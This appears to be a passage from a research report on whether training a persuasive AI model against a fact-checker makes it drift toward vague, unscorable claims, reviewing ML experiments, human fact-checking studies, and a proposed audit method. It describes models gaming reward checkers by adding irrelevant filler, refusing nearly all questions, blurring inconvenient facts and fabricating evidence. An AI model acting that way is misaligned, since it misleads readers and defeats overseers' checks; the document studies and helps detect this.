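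The paper gives conflicting accounts of what happens when training rewards factuality alone. According to its introduction, the model learned to write much shorter and less detailed answers. In the ablation, however, the number of supported claims, which is the paper's own measure of detail, rose from 23.5 to 30.0. The total number of claims fell from about 46 to 40 because unsupported claims more than halved. Chen and colleagues don't reconcile the two accounts. The introduction may describe earlier runs that used plain precision, which favours short answers more than S / (T + 1) does. A factuality reward therefore won't necessarily make a persuader say less.

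These results depend entirely on automatic judges. The researchers used different versions of VeriScore for training and evaluation, so the model is less likely to have merely learned the quirks of one version. But both versions ignore unverifiable claims by design, and no human checked the answers.

### Filler, refusals and three-word answers

Amatya and colleagues trained the same base model with each of five published methods for improving factuality, including the one from Meta, and ran the same tests on the results. The only significant improvements over the base model were one small gain and one artefact of very short answers. This is a weak test of the Meta method because they could run only 400 training steps, about 11% of the original number.

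The researchers define a filler claim as one that is true but doesn't address the question. Under Meta's reward, answers with more filler scored higher. In a run without the relevance term, the researchers asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez. The model wrote that it had no information about him, then explained that garden designers plan gardens and consider the climate and the soil. The factuality part of the reward was 0.93. It would have been zero if the answer had ended after the first statement. Adding the relevance term back would hardly have changed how these two answers ranked, since it is worth at most 0.1.

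It isn't clear that training increased filler, though. After Meta's training, 36% of the model's biographies contained some, which was the bottom of the 36% to 46% range across the methods that gave long answers. The model might have exploited the weakness more in a longer run, but this run shows only that the weakness exists.

Filler is a form of the dilution described in the previous section. Suppose a message contains 20 assertions, of which ten are scorable and seven of those are true. Its accuracy is 70% and its scorable share is 50%. Adding ten true but irrelevant facts raises its accuracy to 85% and its scorable share to 67%, although every false or vague claim is still there. An auditor who tracked only these two numbers would conclude that the persuader had improved. Filler may bore human readers and make the message less persuasive to them, but it may not have that effect on a simulated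 reader.

One of the other methods, KnowRL, gives a clear example of a model that learned to avoid being scored. Its reward for correctness is 2 points for a right answer, 1 for declining to answer and −1 for a wrong answer. If p is the chance of being right, attempting a question earns

2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

on average, which beats the single point for declining only if p is above two thirds. On hard questions, the model should therefore decline nearly always. In four of the five runs by Amatya and colleagues, that is what happened: refusals reached 97% to 100% by the final fifth of training. In the fifth run, which combined a preliminary stage of supervised training with a lower learning rate, refusals stayed around 0.2%. The incentive was the same in all five, so the details of training determined whether the model found the way out.

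The released KnowRL model declined to answer 93.0% of 500 hard factual questions, compared with 10.2% for the model it started from. The number of correct answers fell from nine to two, but reported accuracy rose from 2.00% to 5.71% because the metric leaves out declined questions.

A persuader that refuses loses its whole reward for persuasion. A vague claim protects it from the checker as well as refusing does and may still change the reader's mind, so a persuader trained as in KnowRL would have a stronger incentive to become vague than to refuse.

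With FAITH, another of the five methods, the average biography shrank from 274 words to three. The resulting model had the highest precision in the comparison, but only 0.4 supported claims per biography. The reward probably didn't cause the shortening, since the answers were already that short after the first stage of training, which used short answers as examples.

### Did the answers become harder to check?

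None of these studies was designed to measure the scorable share, but some of the counts Amatya and colleagues publish allow a rough estimate for question answering. Meta's method has a simpler stage before reinforcement learning, in which the original model writes ten answers to each question and is then trained on the one with the highest VeriScore precision. This is a mild form of selection by a fact-checker that ignores vague claims. If such selection favours vagueness, the model should make fewer verifiable claims per sentence after this stage.

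In the reproduction, training did not noticeably lower the number of checkable claims per sentence. VeriScore extracted 2.03 claims per sentence from biographies before training and 2.01 after. In answers to more general instructions, the number rose from 1.33 to 1.72. The answers also got shorter, from about 22 sentences to 15, so the model seems to have cut sentences with little to check in them.

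Another of the five methods, FactAlign, uses SAFE as its checker and rewards F1 at K, with K set to 100. Three rounds of training shortened a small model's answers from 705 words to 593 and raised the number of claims per 100 words from 7.7 to 10.0. This fits the earlier result that F1 at K rewards adding claims. The increase in claims is weaker evidence about vagueness, because SAFE also extracts vague claims and unsupported claims grew faster than supported ones.

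Claims per sentence only roughly measures the scorable share, since one long sentence can contain several claims and an opinion. Still, these numbers don't support the idea that a fact-checker makes a model vague whatever its task. The task probably matters a great deal. A vague sentence in an answer to a factual question earns nothing from the checker and is unlikely to score well with a judge of relevance, so the model has no incentive to add one. But if the model is rewarded for changing readers' beliefs, a vague sentence can earn reward by persuading them.

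## What people did when false claims were penalised

Advertisers, politicians and sellers also gain from persuading people, and they can lose money, votes or their reputation if they make a false claim. To avoid this, they can correct the claim, make it vague or say nothing. A model trained to persuade with a factuality reward has much the same options, so it is useful to know which ones people choose.

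### Lies and vague messages in a game

The clearest evidence that people use vagueness instead of lying comes from a laboratory game. In *Hiding an Inconvenient Truth*, Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters (2010) had 96 people, mostly economics or business students, play it in changing pairs for 21 rounds. In each round, one player, the leader, learns whether a joint project has a low, intermediate or high value. The leader decides whether to contribute to it and, in two of the three versions, sends a message about its value. The follower sees the decision and any message, then also decides whether to contribute.

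Whatever the other player does, a player earns more by contributing if the value is high and less if it is low. At the intermediate value, each player earns 90 points if both contribute and 40 if neither does, but a player who lets the other contribute alone earns 100. A leader who wants the follower to contribute therefore has a reason to hide that the value is only intermediate.

In one version of the game, the leader had to name a single value. In another, the leader could also name several values ("intermediate or high") or send a blank message. Serra-Garcia and colleagues call both kinds of message vague.

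| Actual value | Messages allowed | True and precise | False and precise | Vague or blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Precise only | 82% | 18% | – |
| Low | Precise or vague | 61% | 6% | 33% |
| Intermediate | Precise only | 28% | 72% | – |
| Intermediate | Precise or vague | 28% | 32% | 40% |
| High | Precise only | 91% | 9% | – |
| High | Precise or vague | 78% | 3% | 19% |

When the value was intermediate, vague messages replaced more than half of the precise lies and none of the precise truths, as the substitution hypothesis predicts. However, leaders also sent many vague messages when they had little to hide, and these partly replaced true statements, so some of the vagueness at the intermediate value may not have been an attempt to avoid lying. The samples were also small, with only four independent groups of players per version.

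Nobody punished the leaders for lying, so only their own reluctance discouraged them from doing it. Serra-Garcia and colleagues model this reluctance as a fixed penalty for each lie and no penalty for a vague message, the same form as the fixed penalty per false claim in the earlier algebra. In the model, leaders would have no reason to send vague messages if they disliked them as much as lies.

The game's vague messages differ from most unscorable claims, though. A checker could rate "intermediate or high" because it is general rather than vague, and a blank message contains no claim.

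### Lies that nobody can prove

In *The Way People Lie in Markets* (2022), Tergiman and Villeval describe a repeated game in which one side has information that the other lacks. The uninformed side can detect some lies afterwards, while others remain deniable. When the informed players could build a reputation, they replaced detectable lies with deniable ones.

An earlier version of *The Way People Lie in Markets* describes the effect of reputation differently. In that version, detectable lies became less frequent and the frequency of deniable lies didn't change, so deniable lies became a larger share of the total only because there were fewer detectable ones.

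The definition of drift has the same ambiguity. A persuader that only deletes its false claims counts as having drifted, even though its messages contain no more unscorable claims than before. Deleting false claims is better for readers than replacing each one with a vague claim.

### Italian politicians after a fact-check

Mattozzi, Nocito and Sobbrio (2026), in *Fact-Checking Politicians*, worked with Pagella Politica, Italy's leading political fact-checking organisation. They followed 55 members of parliament for 16 weeks in 2021 and counted unverifiable statements as well as false ones. In each of ten weeks, they randomly chose one politician who had made an incorrect statement the week before, then randomly chose one of that politician's incorrect statements. Pagella Politica published a fact-check of the statement and tagged the politician on Twitter.

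It published no other fact-checks of the 55 during the study, so ten politicians each had one statement checked and the other 45 had none. The researchers collected every statement by these politicians that Italy's main news agencies carried. The table shows weekly averages for the checked politicians before the study's first fact-check, and the estimated effect of being checked. The intervals are approximate, calculated from the published standard errors.

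| Statements per week | Average before | Estimated change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 0.67 | −0.38 | −0.66 to −0.09 |
| Correct | 1.07 | −0.04 | −0.60 to 0.52 |
| All verifiable | 1.73 | −0.42 | −1.17 to 0.34 |
| All statements | 52.17 | −6.53 | −13.1 to 0.1 |

The fact-checked politicians made fewer incorrect statements, an effect that lasted up to eight weeks, but they didn't make more correct ones. On these averages, the correct share of their verifiable statements still rose from about 61% to 78%, because the incorrect ones became rarer. A reader who saw only that percentage might think the politicians were making more correct statements.

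It is less clear whether the politicians' statements also became less verifiable. Mattozzi and colleagues conclude that the politicians tended to replace incorrect statements with unverifiable ones or with silence, and report that the unverifiable proportion rose. But the estimated fall in verifiable statements could be due to chance. In the table's averages, the unverifiable share rose only from about 96.7% to 97.1%, and the number of unverifiable statements fell by about six a week. If the fall in the total is real, the politicians responded mostly by making fewer statements.

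The small change in the share of unverifiable statements doesn't rule out substitution, because so little of what the politicians said was verifiable. If they had replaced every missing incorrect statement with an unverifiable one and otherwise talked as much as before, the share would still have reached only 97.4%. The measure also depends on a machine-learning classifier that first picked out the verifiable statements, and any it missed counted as unverifiable.

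Some of the fall in incorrect statements would probably have happened without a fact-check. Few politicians make a false statement every week, so those who have just made one will tend to make fewer afterwards. When the researchers compared the checked politicians only with others who had also made an incorrect statement the week before, the estimated reduction shrank from 0.38 to 0.27 incorrect statements a week but remained statistically significant. They found similar patterns in a pilot study and an observational study, which brought the total to 20 checked politicians.

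### Warning letters to American legislators

Nyhan and Reifler (2014), in *The Effect of Fact-checking on Elites*, tested whether the threat of a fact-check is enough to make politicians more accurate. They studied 1,169 state legislators in nine US states before the November 2012 election. They sent a third of the legislators three letters saying that PolitiFact had an affiliate in their state and describing the damage a bad rating could do to their reputation and electoral prospects. The rest received either no letters or letters saying only that researchers were studying politicians' accuracy, and the researchers combined these two groups because their results were similar.

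During the campaign, 1.3% of the warned legislators (5 people) and 2.8% of the others (22 people) received a negative PolitiFact rating or had their accuracy questioned in the media. The difference has a one-sided p-value of .028, or about .056 in the more usual two-sided test.

This outcome measures criticism, which a legislator could avoid by getting the facts right or by no longer making factual claims. Nyhan and Reifler found no sign that the warned legislators spoke less, since they received about as much news coverage as the others and had websites of about the same size. But the researchers acknowledge that the warned legislators may have made fewer specific factual claims. Testing this would have required coding the legislators' public statements, which they left for future work.

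The PolitiFact ratings weakly suggest that the warned legislators didn't become vaguer, since PolitiFact should have found less to rate if they had. Based on the published rates, 8 of the roughly 390 warned legislators and 18 of the roughly 780 others were rated, almost the same proportion. Four of the 8 and 14 of the 18 received a negative rating. The warned legislators were still making checkable claims, and those claims may have held up better. With so few ratings, these results could easily be due to chance. PolitiFact might also be just as likely to rate a legislator who had cut ten specific claims to five.

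### Advertisers who needed evidence

In the early 1970s, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, began requiring advertisers to have evidence for their claims. Previously, it had to prove that an advertisement was deceptive. Under the new "substantiation" programme, an advertiser could break the law by making a claim without a reasonable basis for it, even if the claim later proved true. After reviewing the programme, the FTC (1984) described its objective as a marketplace free of unfair and deceptive practices.

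A toothpaste maker with no study to support "cuts cavities by 30%" could run one, drop the claim, or switch to puffery (vague praise such as "for a smile you'll love"). The way VeriScore treats unconfirmed claims and opinions creates a similar incentive to be vague.

In *Did the Federal Trade Commission's Advertising Substantiation Program Promote More Credible Advertising?*, Sauer and Leffler (1990) examined changes in how much firms advertised, which media they used, the wealth of media companies and the progress of new entrants. They concluded that the evidence suggested the programme had made advertising more credible. That finding goes against a simple prediction that advertisers would switch to puffery, since an industry that mostly did so would have little reason to become more credible.

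However, these measures are indirect, and consumers might have trusted specific claims more while seeing fewer of them. To check, researchers would need to classify the claims in advertisements from before and after the programme. Old magazines make this possible, and *Advertising Substantiation and Advertiser Response* (Healey and Kassarjian, 1983) is a content analysis of magazine advertisements.

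How much an advertiser loses by dropping a claim also depends on whether the claim was persuading anyone. In *Why Wonder Bread Lost No Dough*, Higgins and McChesney try to explain why FTC action against an advertiser can sharply reduce the value of its shares, but has no such effect when the FTC announces an investigation and a settlement at the same time. Part of their explanation is that many of the messages the FTC challenges aren't material to consumers. For those messages, v in the earlier algebra is close to zero, so an advertiser could drop the claim without needing a vague replacement.

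### Reputation, law and suspicious readers

The politicians had reputations to protect. Those in the Italian study who had already received a negative fact-check in the previous year responded at least as strongly as the others. Mattozzi and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that the false claims were honest mistakes, and suggest that each further exposure may harm a politician more than the last. A model being trained to persuade has no such history, and under a fixed penalty it loses the same amount for every false claim.

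Pagella Politica checked one statement by each of ten politicians, so they had little chance to learn by trial and error which kinds of statement it would skip. In training, a checker can score every draft, which gives a model more chance to learn this. The politicians' small shift toward such statements is therefore not strong evidence that a model trained to persuade would shift only a little.

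A politician can also decline an interview, but a persuader that stays silent loses its reward for persuasion. If politicians in Italy responded mainly by staying silent, the Italian finding may understate how much a persuader would turn to unscorable claims.

Legal liability can penalise vagueness in a way that a checker usually doesn't. *Vague Lies*, a theoretical paper, models a seller whose advice to customers about a complex product, such as insurance, can be biased, imprecise or both. Imprecise advice makes the seller harder to convict but raises the expected fine if it is convicted. A checker that drops vague claims offers the same protection without the larger fine. In the model's equilibrium, bias and imprecision are complements, so a seller has more reason to be imprecise when its advice is more biased. If this holds for persuaders, the incentive to be vague should be greatest when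 the assigned position has the least support.

If readers distrusted vague claims, the claims would be less persuasive, which could remove much of the incentive to make them. Followers in the laboratory game had good reason to be suspicious of vague claims, because leaders usually said the value was high when it was. In the 15 cases where a leader contributed and described the value as "intermediate or high", it was high only twice. Followers still contributed about 71% of the time when leaders did this, compared with 87% when the leader contributed and called the value high, though the difference could be due to chance.

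But the followers may not have found the vague messages convincing. They contributed 74% of the time even when a contributing leader openly called the value intermediate, so they seem to have followed what the leader did and paid little attention to the message. A persuader can't put its own money into the project. It has only its words to persuade with, and readers might examine them more closely.

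Substantiation may also have worked partly by changing which claims consumers trusted. Consumers who know that advertisers need evidence for specific claims have a reason to trust those claims more and puffery less, which rewards advertisers for being precise. A factuality reward can have this effect only if readers know about the checker, or if the developer builds that knowledge into the simulated reader.

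Mattozzi and colleagues argue that the shift to unverifiable statements is probably good for voters as long as such statements persuade less than verifiable ones. They add that democratic accountability depends on statements that people can check. The condition that unverifiable statements persuade less also applies to a persuader's readers, but training can undermine it by selecting the most persuasive claims that can't be scored.

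## Testing a persuader for drift

The Italian researchers could look for a shift toward unverifiable statements only because they had collected every statement by the politicians that news agencies reported, including those no fact-checker could rate. An evaluation that keeps only the claims a checker extracts can't detect drift. A test for drift should count what the checker leaves out, compare the right versions of the model, and then try to find out whether any extra vagueness is evasion or honest caution.

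### Three versions of one model

The test needs an untrained model, a copy trained only to persuade, and a copy trained to persuade with a factuality reward. All three write messages from the same prompts, with the same assigned positions and length limit.

Drift is the difference between the two trained copies, because only one was trained with the factuality reward. Persuasion training alone can change how checkable a message is. In the courtroom game, it led persuaders to invent documents and exact times, and in the UK experiments, selecting replies for belief change added checkable claims. Suppose the scorable share is 0.60 before training, 0.70 after training for persuasion, and 0.60 after training for persuasion and factuality. A comparison with the untrained model would show no drift, although the factuality reward lowered the share by 0.10. If vague appeals work well on a simulated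 reader, persuasion training alone might instead lower the share to 0.50, and a comparison with the untrained model would make that fall look like an effect of the factuality reward.

The two trained copies should also have the same starting point, training prompts and number of steps. Wei and colleagues break down their penalty's effect on distortive and coercive strategies by comparing persuaders trained for 100 steps without the penalty and 200 steps with it. That is enough to see whether the penalty works, but in a test for drift, the extra 100 steps could also explain any difference between the copies.

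One training run per version isn't enough to test for drift. In the reproduction of KnowRL described earlier, four of five runs ended in almost total refusal and the fifth in almost no refusal, even though all five had the same incentive. A developer who trains each version only once could find drift, or miss it, by chance.

### Listing every assertion

The next step is to split each message into assertions, using the coding rules given earlier. The list includes forecasts and appeals to experts as well as checkable figures, such as the average speed of a bus. It should not come from the checker, because the checker's extractor may skip the claims the test is meant to find. If it did, the scorable share would be close to 100% for every version.

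The courtroom auditor described earlier nearly makes a full list, because it also records which evidence items the prosecutor used. But under its instructions, a repeated evidence item counts only once per game, and no such rule covers unsupported characterisations. A prosecutor who calls the defendant suspicious in all three rounds could therefore look vaguer than one who repeats the same testimony three times. A drift test should count repetitions the same way for evidence and characterisations.

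A language model can write the first draft of the list, but the result depends on how the question is framed. Wei and colleagues found that their judge couldn't reliably identify fabricated evidence when they simply asked it to, so they had it sort unsupported claims into categories. For drift, asking the model to assign every assertion to a type will probably work better than asking which ones are vague.

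### Coding a sample by hand

Two people should then code the same sample of messages without knowing which version wrote them. Fifty messages per version, with about 20 assertions each, would give about 1,000 assertions per version.

The auditor should report how often the coders agree and how much of that agreement is better than chance. Suppose each coder calls two thirds of the assertions scorable and they agree on 85%. Chance alone would produce agreement on about 56%, so Cohen's kappa is

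(0.85 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) = 0.66

It helps to report kappa separately for scorability and claim type, because coders may agree that "this is a tax on the poor" can't be scored but disagree about whether it is a value judgement or a generality.

Random coding errors make drift look smaller. If coders get 10% of the scorable claims and 10% of the unscorable ones wrong, true shares of 0.70 and 0.55 become 0.66 and 0.54, and the difference shrinks from 0.15 to 0.12. Errors that depend on the model version are more dangerous because they can create a difference where there is none. A coder who knows which version was trained against a fact-checker may look harder for vagueness in its messages, so coders should not be told.

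### What to compute

The table lists six measures, with the direction in which drift should move each one and another possible cause of the same movement.

| Measure | Calculation | Under drift | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorable share | Scorable claims divided by all assertions | Falls | The persuader deleted false claims and added nothing |
| Scored claims per 100 words | Claims the checker rates, divided by words, times 100 | Falls | More stories, questions or pleasantries |
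| Zero-claim messages | Share of messages in which the checker rates nothing | Rises | Refusals or very short messages |
| Named sources per statistic | Sources named for statistics, divided by the number of statistics | Falls | A more conversational style |
| Specificity | Names, dates and numbers divided by words | Falls | Topics with few published figures |
| Hedge rate | Hedged assertions divided by all assertions | Rises | Honest caution |

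The auditor should also publish the counts behind the ratios, because a persuader that gives only two statistics in 200 messages, both with a source, scores a perfect 1.0 for sourcing. The counts also show whether a persuader raised its scorable share by adding filler without removing any unscorable assertions.

### A checker the persuader hasn't met

A persuader may have learned to evade only the checker it was trained against. The auditor can test for this by scoring the same messages with a second checker, ideally one that uses a different language model and a different rule for selecting claims. If the persuader trained against VeriScore, which extracts only verifiable claims, a good second checker would be one like SAFE, which extracts nearly everything.

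Suppose the training checker gives a scorable share of 0.70 for the persuasion-only version and 0.55 for the version with a factuality reward, while the second checker gives 0.70 and 0.68. Most of the claims missing from the training checker's count are then still checkable, and the persuader has learned wordings that this checker fails to detect. Some of those claims may be false. If both checkers show the full drop, the persuader has probably shifted to claims that are hard for any checker to score. Hand coding should show the same pattern, since the type of a claim doesn't depend on which checker is used.

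Running each checker twice on the same messages also helps. Amatya and colleagues showed, by running VeriScore repeatedly, that extraction is noisy, so a small difference between checkers may be due to chance.

### Controlling for length and topic

If all versions answer the same prompts, the auditor can control for topic by subtracting one version's scorable share from the other's on each prompt. When the prompts differ, the auditor can use a regression for a similar purpose. Wei and colleagues used a related method to find out which strategies persuaded their juror. For each game, they subtracted the average effect of the case and the average effect of the combination of model and prompt, repeating both adjustments until the numbers stopped changing. They then left out each of the 100 cases in turn to see how much the result depended on it. An auditor can do the same with topics. If the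 scorable share no longer falls when the congestion charge is left out, the original fall isn't evidence of general drift.

Length is harder to handle because the factuality reward may change it. If the persuader deletes doubtful claims, its messages get shorter, and adjusting for length would remove part of the effect the test is meant to measure. But without an adjustment, a short message may have a low scorable share only because its opening and closing appeals take up more of it. The auditor can report the difference with and without the adjustment, and run a version of the test that asks for a fixed length, such as 200 words.

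### A worked example

Suppose each version writes 200 messages, one for each prompt. The average scorable share is 0.70 for the persuasion-only version and 0.55 for the version with a factuality reward. Within each version, the share varies between messages with a standard deviation of 0.20. The difference is 0.15, and its standard error is

√(0.20² / 200 + 0.20² / 200) = 0.02

The 95% interval therefore runs from about 0.11 to 0.19, well above zero. A test of this size has about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.056.

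The calculation treats each message as one observation because assertions in the same message tend to resemble one another. Counting each message's 20 assertions separately would give 4,000 observations per version and a standard error of 0.011, which is too small.

Using the same prompts for both versions can make the estimate more precise. If the two versions' shares correlate at 0.5 across prompts, the standard error falls to 0.014. But if the prompts cover only a few topics, differences in drift between topics add to the error. Suppose the original standard error is 0.02, there are 20 topics, and drift varies between topics with a standard deviation of 0.10. The topics then contribute a standard error of 0.10/√20, or 0.022. The combined standard error is 0.03, and the interval widens to between 0.09 and 0.21. None of these figures includes variation between training runs.

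The difference of 0.15 could also arise in two very different ways. The table shows average counts per message, assuming the persuasion-only version makes 20 assertions.

| | Persuasion only | False or doubtful claims made vague | False or doubtful claims deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorable claims | 14 | 11 | 7.3 |
| Unscorable claims | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| All assertions | 20 | 20 | 13.3 |
| Scorable share | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

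Only the version that made claims vague gives the reader more unscorable claims. This difference shows up in the claim counts but not in the share of claims that are unscorable.

### Tools for finding hedges

Coding by hand is slow, so auditors will want software to process every message. Hedge detection is the oldest of the relevant tasks. *The CoNLL-2010 Shared Task* (Farkas, Vincze and colleagues, 2010) describes a contest in which 23 teams built systems to find uncertain sentences in biology papers and Wikipedia articles, or to mark which words a hedge applied to. Two linguists labelled the texts, and a chief annotator resolved their disagreements. In the Wikipedia texts, a sentence counted as uncertain if it contained a weasel phrase, such as "some people claim".

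Different systems came first on the two kinds of text. The best system on Wikipedia found 52% of the uncertain sentences, and 72% of the sentences it flagged were really uncertain. Its F1 score, which combines those two percentages, was 60.2, compared with 86.4 for the best system on the biology papers. Farkas and colleagues suggest that hedges in biology follow fairly simple patterns, while weasel phrases are more diverse. Campaign messages probably have more in common with Wikipedia's weasel phrases than with biology papers.

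Progress since then has been modest. Katerenchuk and Levitan (2024), in *You should probably read this*, reached 70.2 on the same Wikipedia data, compared with 67.5 for the earlier system they aimed to beat. The data may be part of the problem. *Hedge detection as a lens on framing in the GMO debates* (2012) points out that some of the phrases labelled as cues are as specific as "certain leisure or cultural activities", which would do little to help a system find weasel phrases in a message about traffic.

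A detector this weak can still show a trend. According to the published counts, the best Wikipedia system of 2010 flagged about 52% of uncertain sentences and 6% of the others. If the true share of hedged sentences rose from 20% to 40%, the measured share would rise from about 15% to 24%, which is in the right direction but less than half the true increase. The comparison is only reliable if the detector's error rates are the same for both versions of the persuader. If training taught the persuader to use unusual hedges, the measured share might not rise.

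The simplest alternative is a word list. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses a dozen entries, including "might", "probably" and "unclear", and ignores a match if one of the three words before it is a negation such as "not" or "never". Anyone can see why such a list flagged a sentence, but it would miss "experts increasingly agree", and it has the same weaknesses as the search for weasel words described earlier.

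Other tools rate how certain a sentence sounds. *Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models* (2024) uses a model trained on people's ratings, from one to six, of sentences from news articles and scientific papers. For *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), researchers trained three copies of Llama-3.1-8B per language, each to imitate one annotator who had labelled answers as weakly, moderately or strongly certain. The copies' majority vote decided the label. The annotators' agreement with one another was only fair to moderate, which limits how reliable a model that imitates them can be.

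A large language model can also extract hedges if its prompt contains examples. The prompt in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) includes phrases that few word lists would contain, such as "sounds familiar" and "is what comes to mind". Its examples are short answers to factual questions, so an auditor should replace them with sentences from persuasive messages.

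### Tools for vagueness and specificity

VAGO, which Icard, Claveau and colleagues (2023) describe in *Measuring vagueness and subjectivity in texts*, scores vagueness with a dictionary. It divides vague expressions into four categories: approximation ("approximately"), generality ("at most"), degree ("old") and what Icard and colleagues call combinatorial vagueness, which covers words with several dimensions of meaning, such as "good" or "intelligent". A sentence's vagueness score is the number of vague expressions divided by the number of words. Its detail score is

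detail = P / N

where P is the number of named entities (people, places, dates, institutions and numbers) and N is the number of words. A third score, P / (P + V), compares the named entities with the number of vague expressions, V.

The detail score is a simple measure of specificity that counts entities per word. "After the town cut its limit to 20, road injuries fell by 8% in two years" has three entities in 16 words, so it scores 0.19. "Towns that slow their traffic see a dramatic difference in safety" has none and scores zero. But changing 8% to a false 40% leaves the score at 0.19, and a forecast scores higher for mentioning 2040. Classifiers trained to label sentences as general or specific can use more of the sentence, though one trained on news articles would need to be checked again on hand-coded persuasive messages.

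Icard and colleagues tried VAGO on ten sentences that the Pew Research Center had used to test whether Americans could distinguish facts from opinions. VAGO labelled all five opinions correctly but classed three of the five facts as opinions. Two of the errors came from treating "highest" and "largest" as subjective, even in sentences about health costs and government spending. VAGO could therefore rate a persuader as more subjective for writing more about which city has the highest air pollution, even though those claims can be checked.

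In a set of 10,969 French articles, VAGO also rated the satirical ones as vaguer, more subjective and less detailed on average than regular news. Icard and colleagues then trained a neural network to reproduce VAGO's dictionary-based scores. The network explained 86% of the variation in VAGO's scores for subjective vagueness and 95% for factual vagueness. These figures don't measure how well VAGO or the network matches human judgement.

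VAGO's vagueness scores also don't measure truth. *A Multi-Label Dataset of French Fake News* (2024) compared them with human labels and found that vagueness correlated with "Subjective", "Opinions" and "Exaggeration" but not with "Fake News" or "False Information".

VAGO's main weakness for detecting drift is its dictionary's coverage. Of the 1,640 terms, 1,570 were in the combinatorial category and only 18 in the generality category. *HYBRINFOX at CheckThat! 2024 -- Task 2* (2024) describes a later English version with 1,500 combinatorial terms out of 1,614. Such a dictionary suits evaluative claims, but it will probably miss "without the charge, traffic would have doubled", which contains no vague adjective, and most claims about private motives. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) applies VAGO's formulas to texts from an AI-driven influence campaign, so they can run on machine-written persuasion.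 An auditor would still need other tools for predictions and counterfactuals.

A single text-level score can also mislead. VAGO defines a text's vagueness as the share of its sentences with at least one vague expression, so longer sentences make a text look vaguer even if the proportion of vague words stays the same.

| Tool | Task | Result against human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Best biology system of 2010 (Farkas and colleagues) | Uncertain sentences, biology papers | F1 of 86.4 |
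| Best Wikipedia system of 2010 (Farkas and colleagues) | Uncertain sentences, Wikipedia | F1 of 60.2 |
| Katerenchuk and Levitan | Uncertain sentences, Wikipedia | F1 of 70.2 |
| VAGO (Icard and colleagues) | Fact or opinion | 7 of 10 sentences correct |
| Courtroom auditor (Wei and colleagues) | Six most used forbidden strategies | 91% agreement, kappa 0.78 |

The last row looks best, but the annotators saw the auditor's verdicts before giving their own. They also judged whether a strategy appeared anywhere in a game, which is easier than coding each assertion. An auditor should run any tool on the hand-coded sample first, because the comparison would be unreliable if the tool's error rates differed between the persuasion-only version and the version with a factuality reward.

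### Honest caution

If the test finds drift, some of it may be desirable, because people who are unsure of a fact should say something less precise. Yaniv and Foster (1995) described this as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness, which is close to Russell's point about vague beliefs. A persuader has improved if it used to state without support that the charge would cut traffic by 15% and now gives a range of "between 5% and 25%".

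Some methods deliberately make models claim less. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) describes conformal factuality, which breaks a long answer into claims and drops the uncertain ones until the rest meets a chosen standard of accuracy. Conformal methods are statistical methods that use examples with known answers to set a threshold, so that the error rate on similar new examples stays below a chosen limit with high probability.

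Jiang and colleagues kept uncertain claims but made them less specific. They sampled 100 answers to each question from a small Llama model and grouped the ones that meant the same thing. Starting with the most common answer, they added similar answers to form larger and larger sets, and GPT-4o wrote a claim to cover each set. If the model mostly dated an event to 2020, but sometimes to 2019 or 2016, the first claim would give the year 2020 and a later one would cover 2019 as well. They used questions with known answers to choose how large the set had to be for the claims to reach a target accuracy.

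On two sets of factual questions, accuracy rose as the claims became less specific, and it stayed within the guaranteed range on questions that the researchers hadn't used to set the threshold. They also trained a model to make claims less specific. It left the founding date of the United States unchanged at every confidence level they required, but it changed the birth date of a man called Miguel Díaz from "May 8, 1994" to "the year 1994", and then, at a higher confidence level, to "a day that is not a typical or common birthdate".

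The second version of the birth date shows honest backing off. It is less informative but still checkable, and it would be right even if the model had the wrong day. The third version tells the reader almost nothing, and a checker would struggle to rate it. Jiang and colleagues deliberately chose a measure of accuracy that doesn't penalise general claims, so the score didn't discourage empty ones like this. Even a method designed for honest caution can therefore produce claims that look like drift.

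An auditor can't tell evasion from caution by wording alone. In *Saying More Than They Know*, Bakhshi (2026) distinguishes genuine markers of uncertainty, such as "may" or a reference to evidence, from "performed hesitancy", which sounds uncertain without limiting the claim. Performed hesitancy was about twice as dense in 75 essays by language models as in 150 texts by human experts and non-experts. But the models, unlike the human writers, were told to acknowledge a counterargument and engage honestly with uncertainty, which may explain part of the difference. Bakhshi also treats "some studies suggest" as a sign of proportionate caution, but a persuader could write the same words about studies that don't exist. The auditor also has to know which facts the model had and how sure it was of them.

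### Blurring only the inconvenient facts

An honestly cautious persuader should be vague about facts it is unsure of, whether or not they help its case, while an evasive one should be vague mainly about facts that hurt it. The auditor can test for evasion by giving the persuader a fact sheet and randomly varying one figure. Half of the prompts might put support for the congestion charge at 62%, and the other half at 48%. Since every prompt states the figure, uncertainty can't explain why the model replaces one figure with a vague phrase more often than the other.

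Ordinary campaigners also soften awkward facts, so the persuasion-only version again provides the baseline. Suppose the results are these:

| Figure on the fact sheet | Persuasion only: made vague | With factuality reward: made vague |
|---|---|---|
| 62% support | 10% | 12% |
| 48% support | 25% | 55% |

The gap in blurring between convenient and inconvenient figures grows from 15 points to 43, so the factuality reward added 28 points of selective blurring. General caution would have raised the rates in both rows by similar amounts. The auditor should count omissions and false figures separately, because a persuader that used to write "two thirds support it" and now leaves out the poll has omitted the figure rather than blurred it.

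Another check is to reverse the assigned position. When the persuader argues against the charge, the 48% figure helps its case. If it then quotes the poll exactly, the poll's reliability doesn't explain its earlier vagueness.

### Asking for the precise version

A fact sheet can't cover everything a persuader says. For vague claims it doesn't cover, the auditor can ask the model for the missing detail, such as the share of residents who supported the charge in the latest poll. If the model repeatedly gives the correct figure, it could have included that figure in its original text.

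Wei and colleagues' probes of their courtroom persuaders are a good template for this test. To find out whether the persuaders could recognise their own fabrications, they collected 100 fabricated claims from each of three points in training (the start, step 50 and step 100). They then asked the model at each point whether the claims were true, using two versions of the question. In the direct version, the model saw only the case background, the evidence and the claim. In the in-role version, it saw the trial up to just before the fabrication, and then the judge interrupted with a question that the model had to answer truthfully for the court record.

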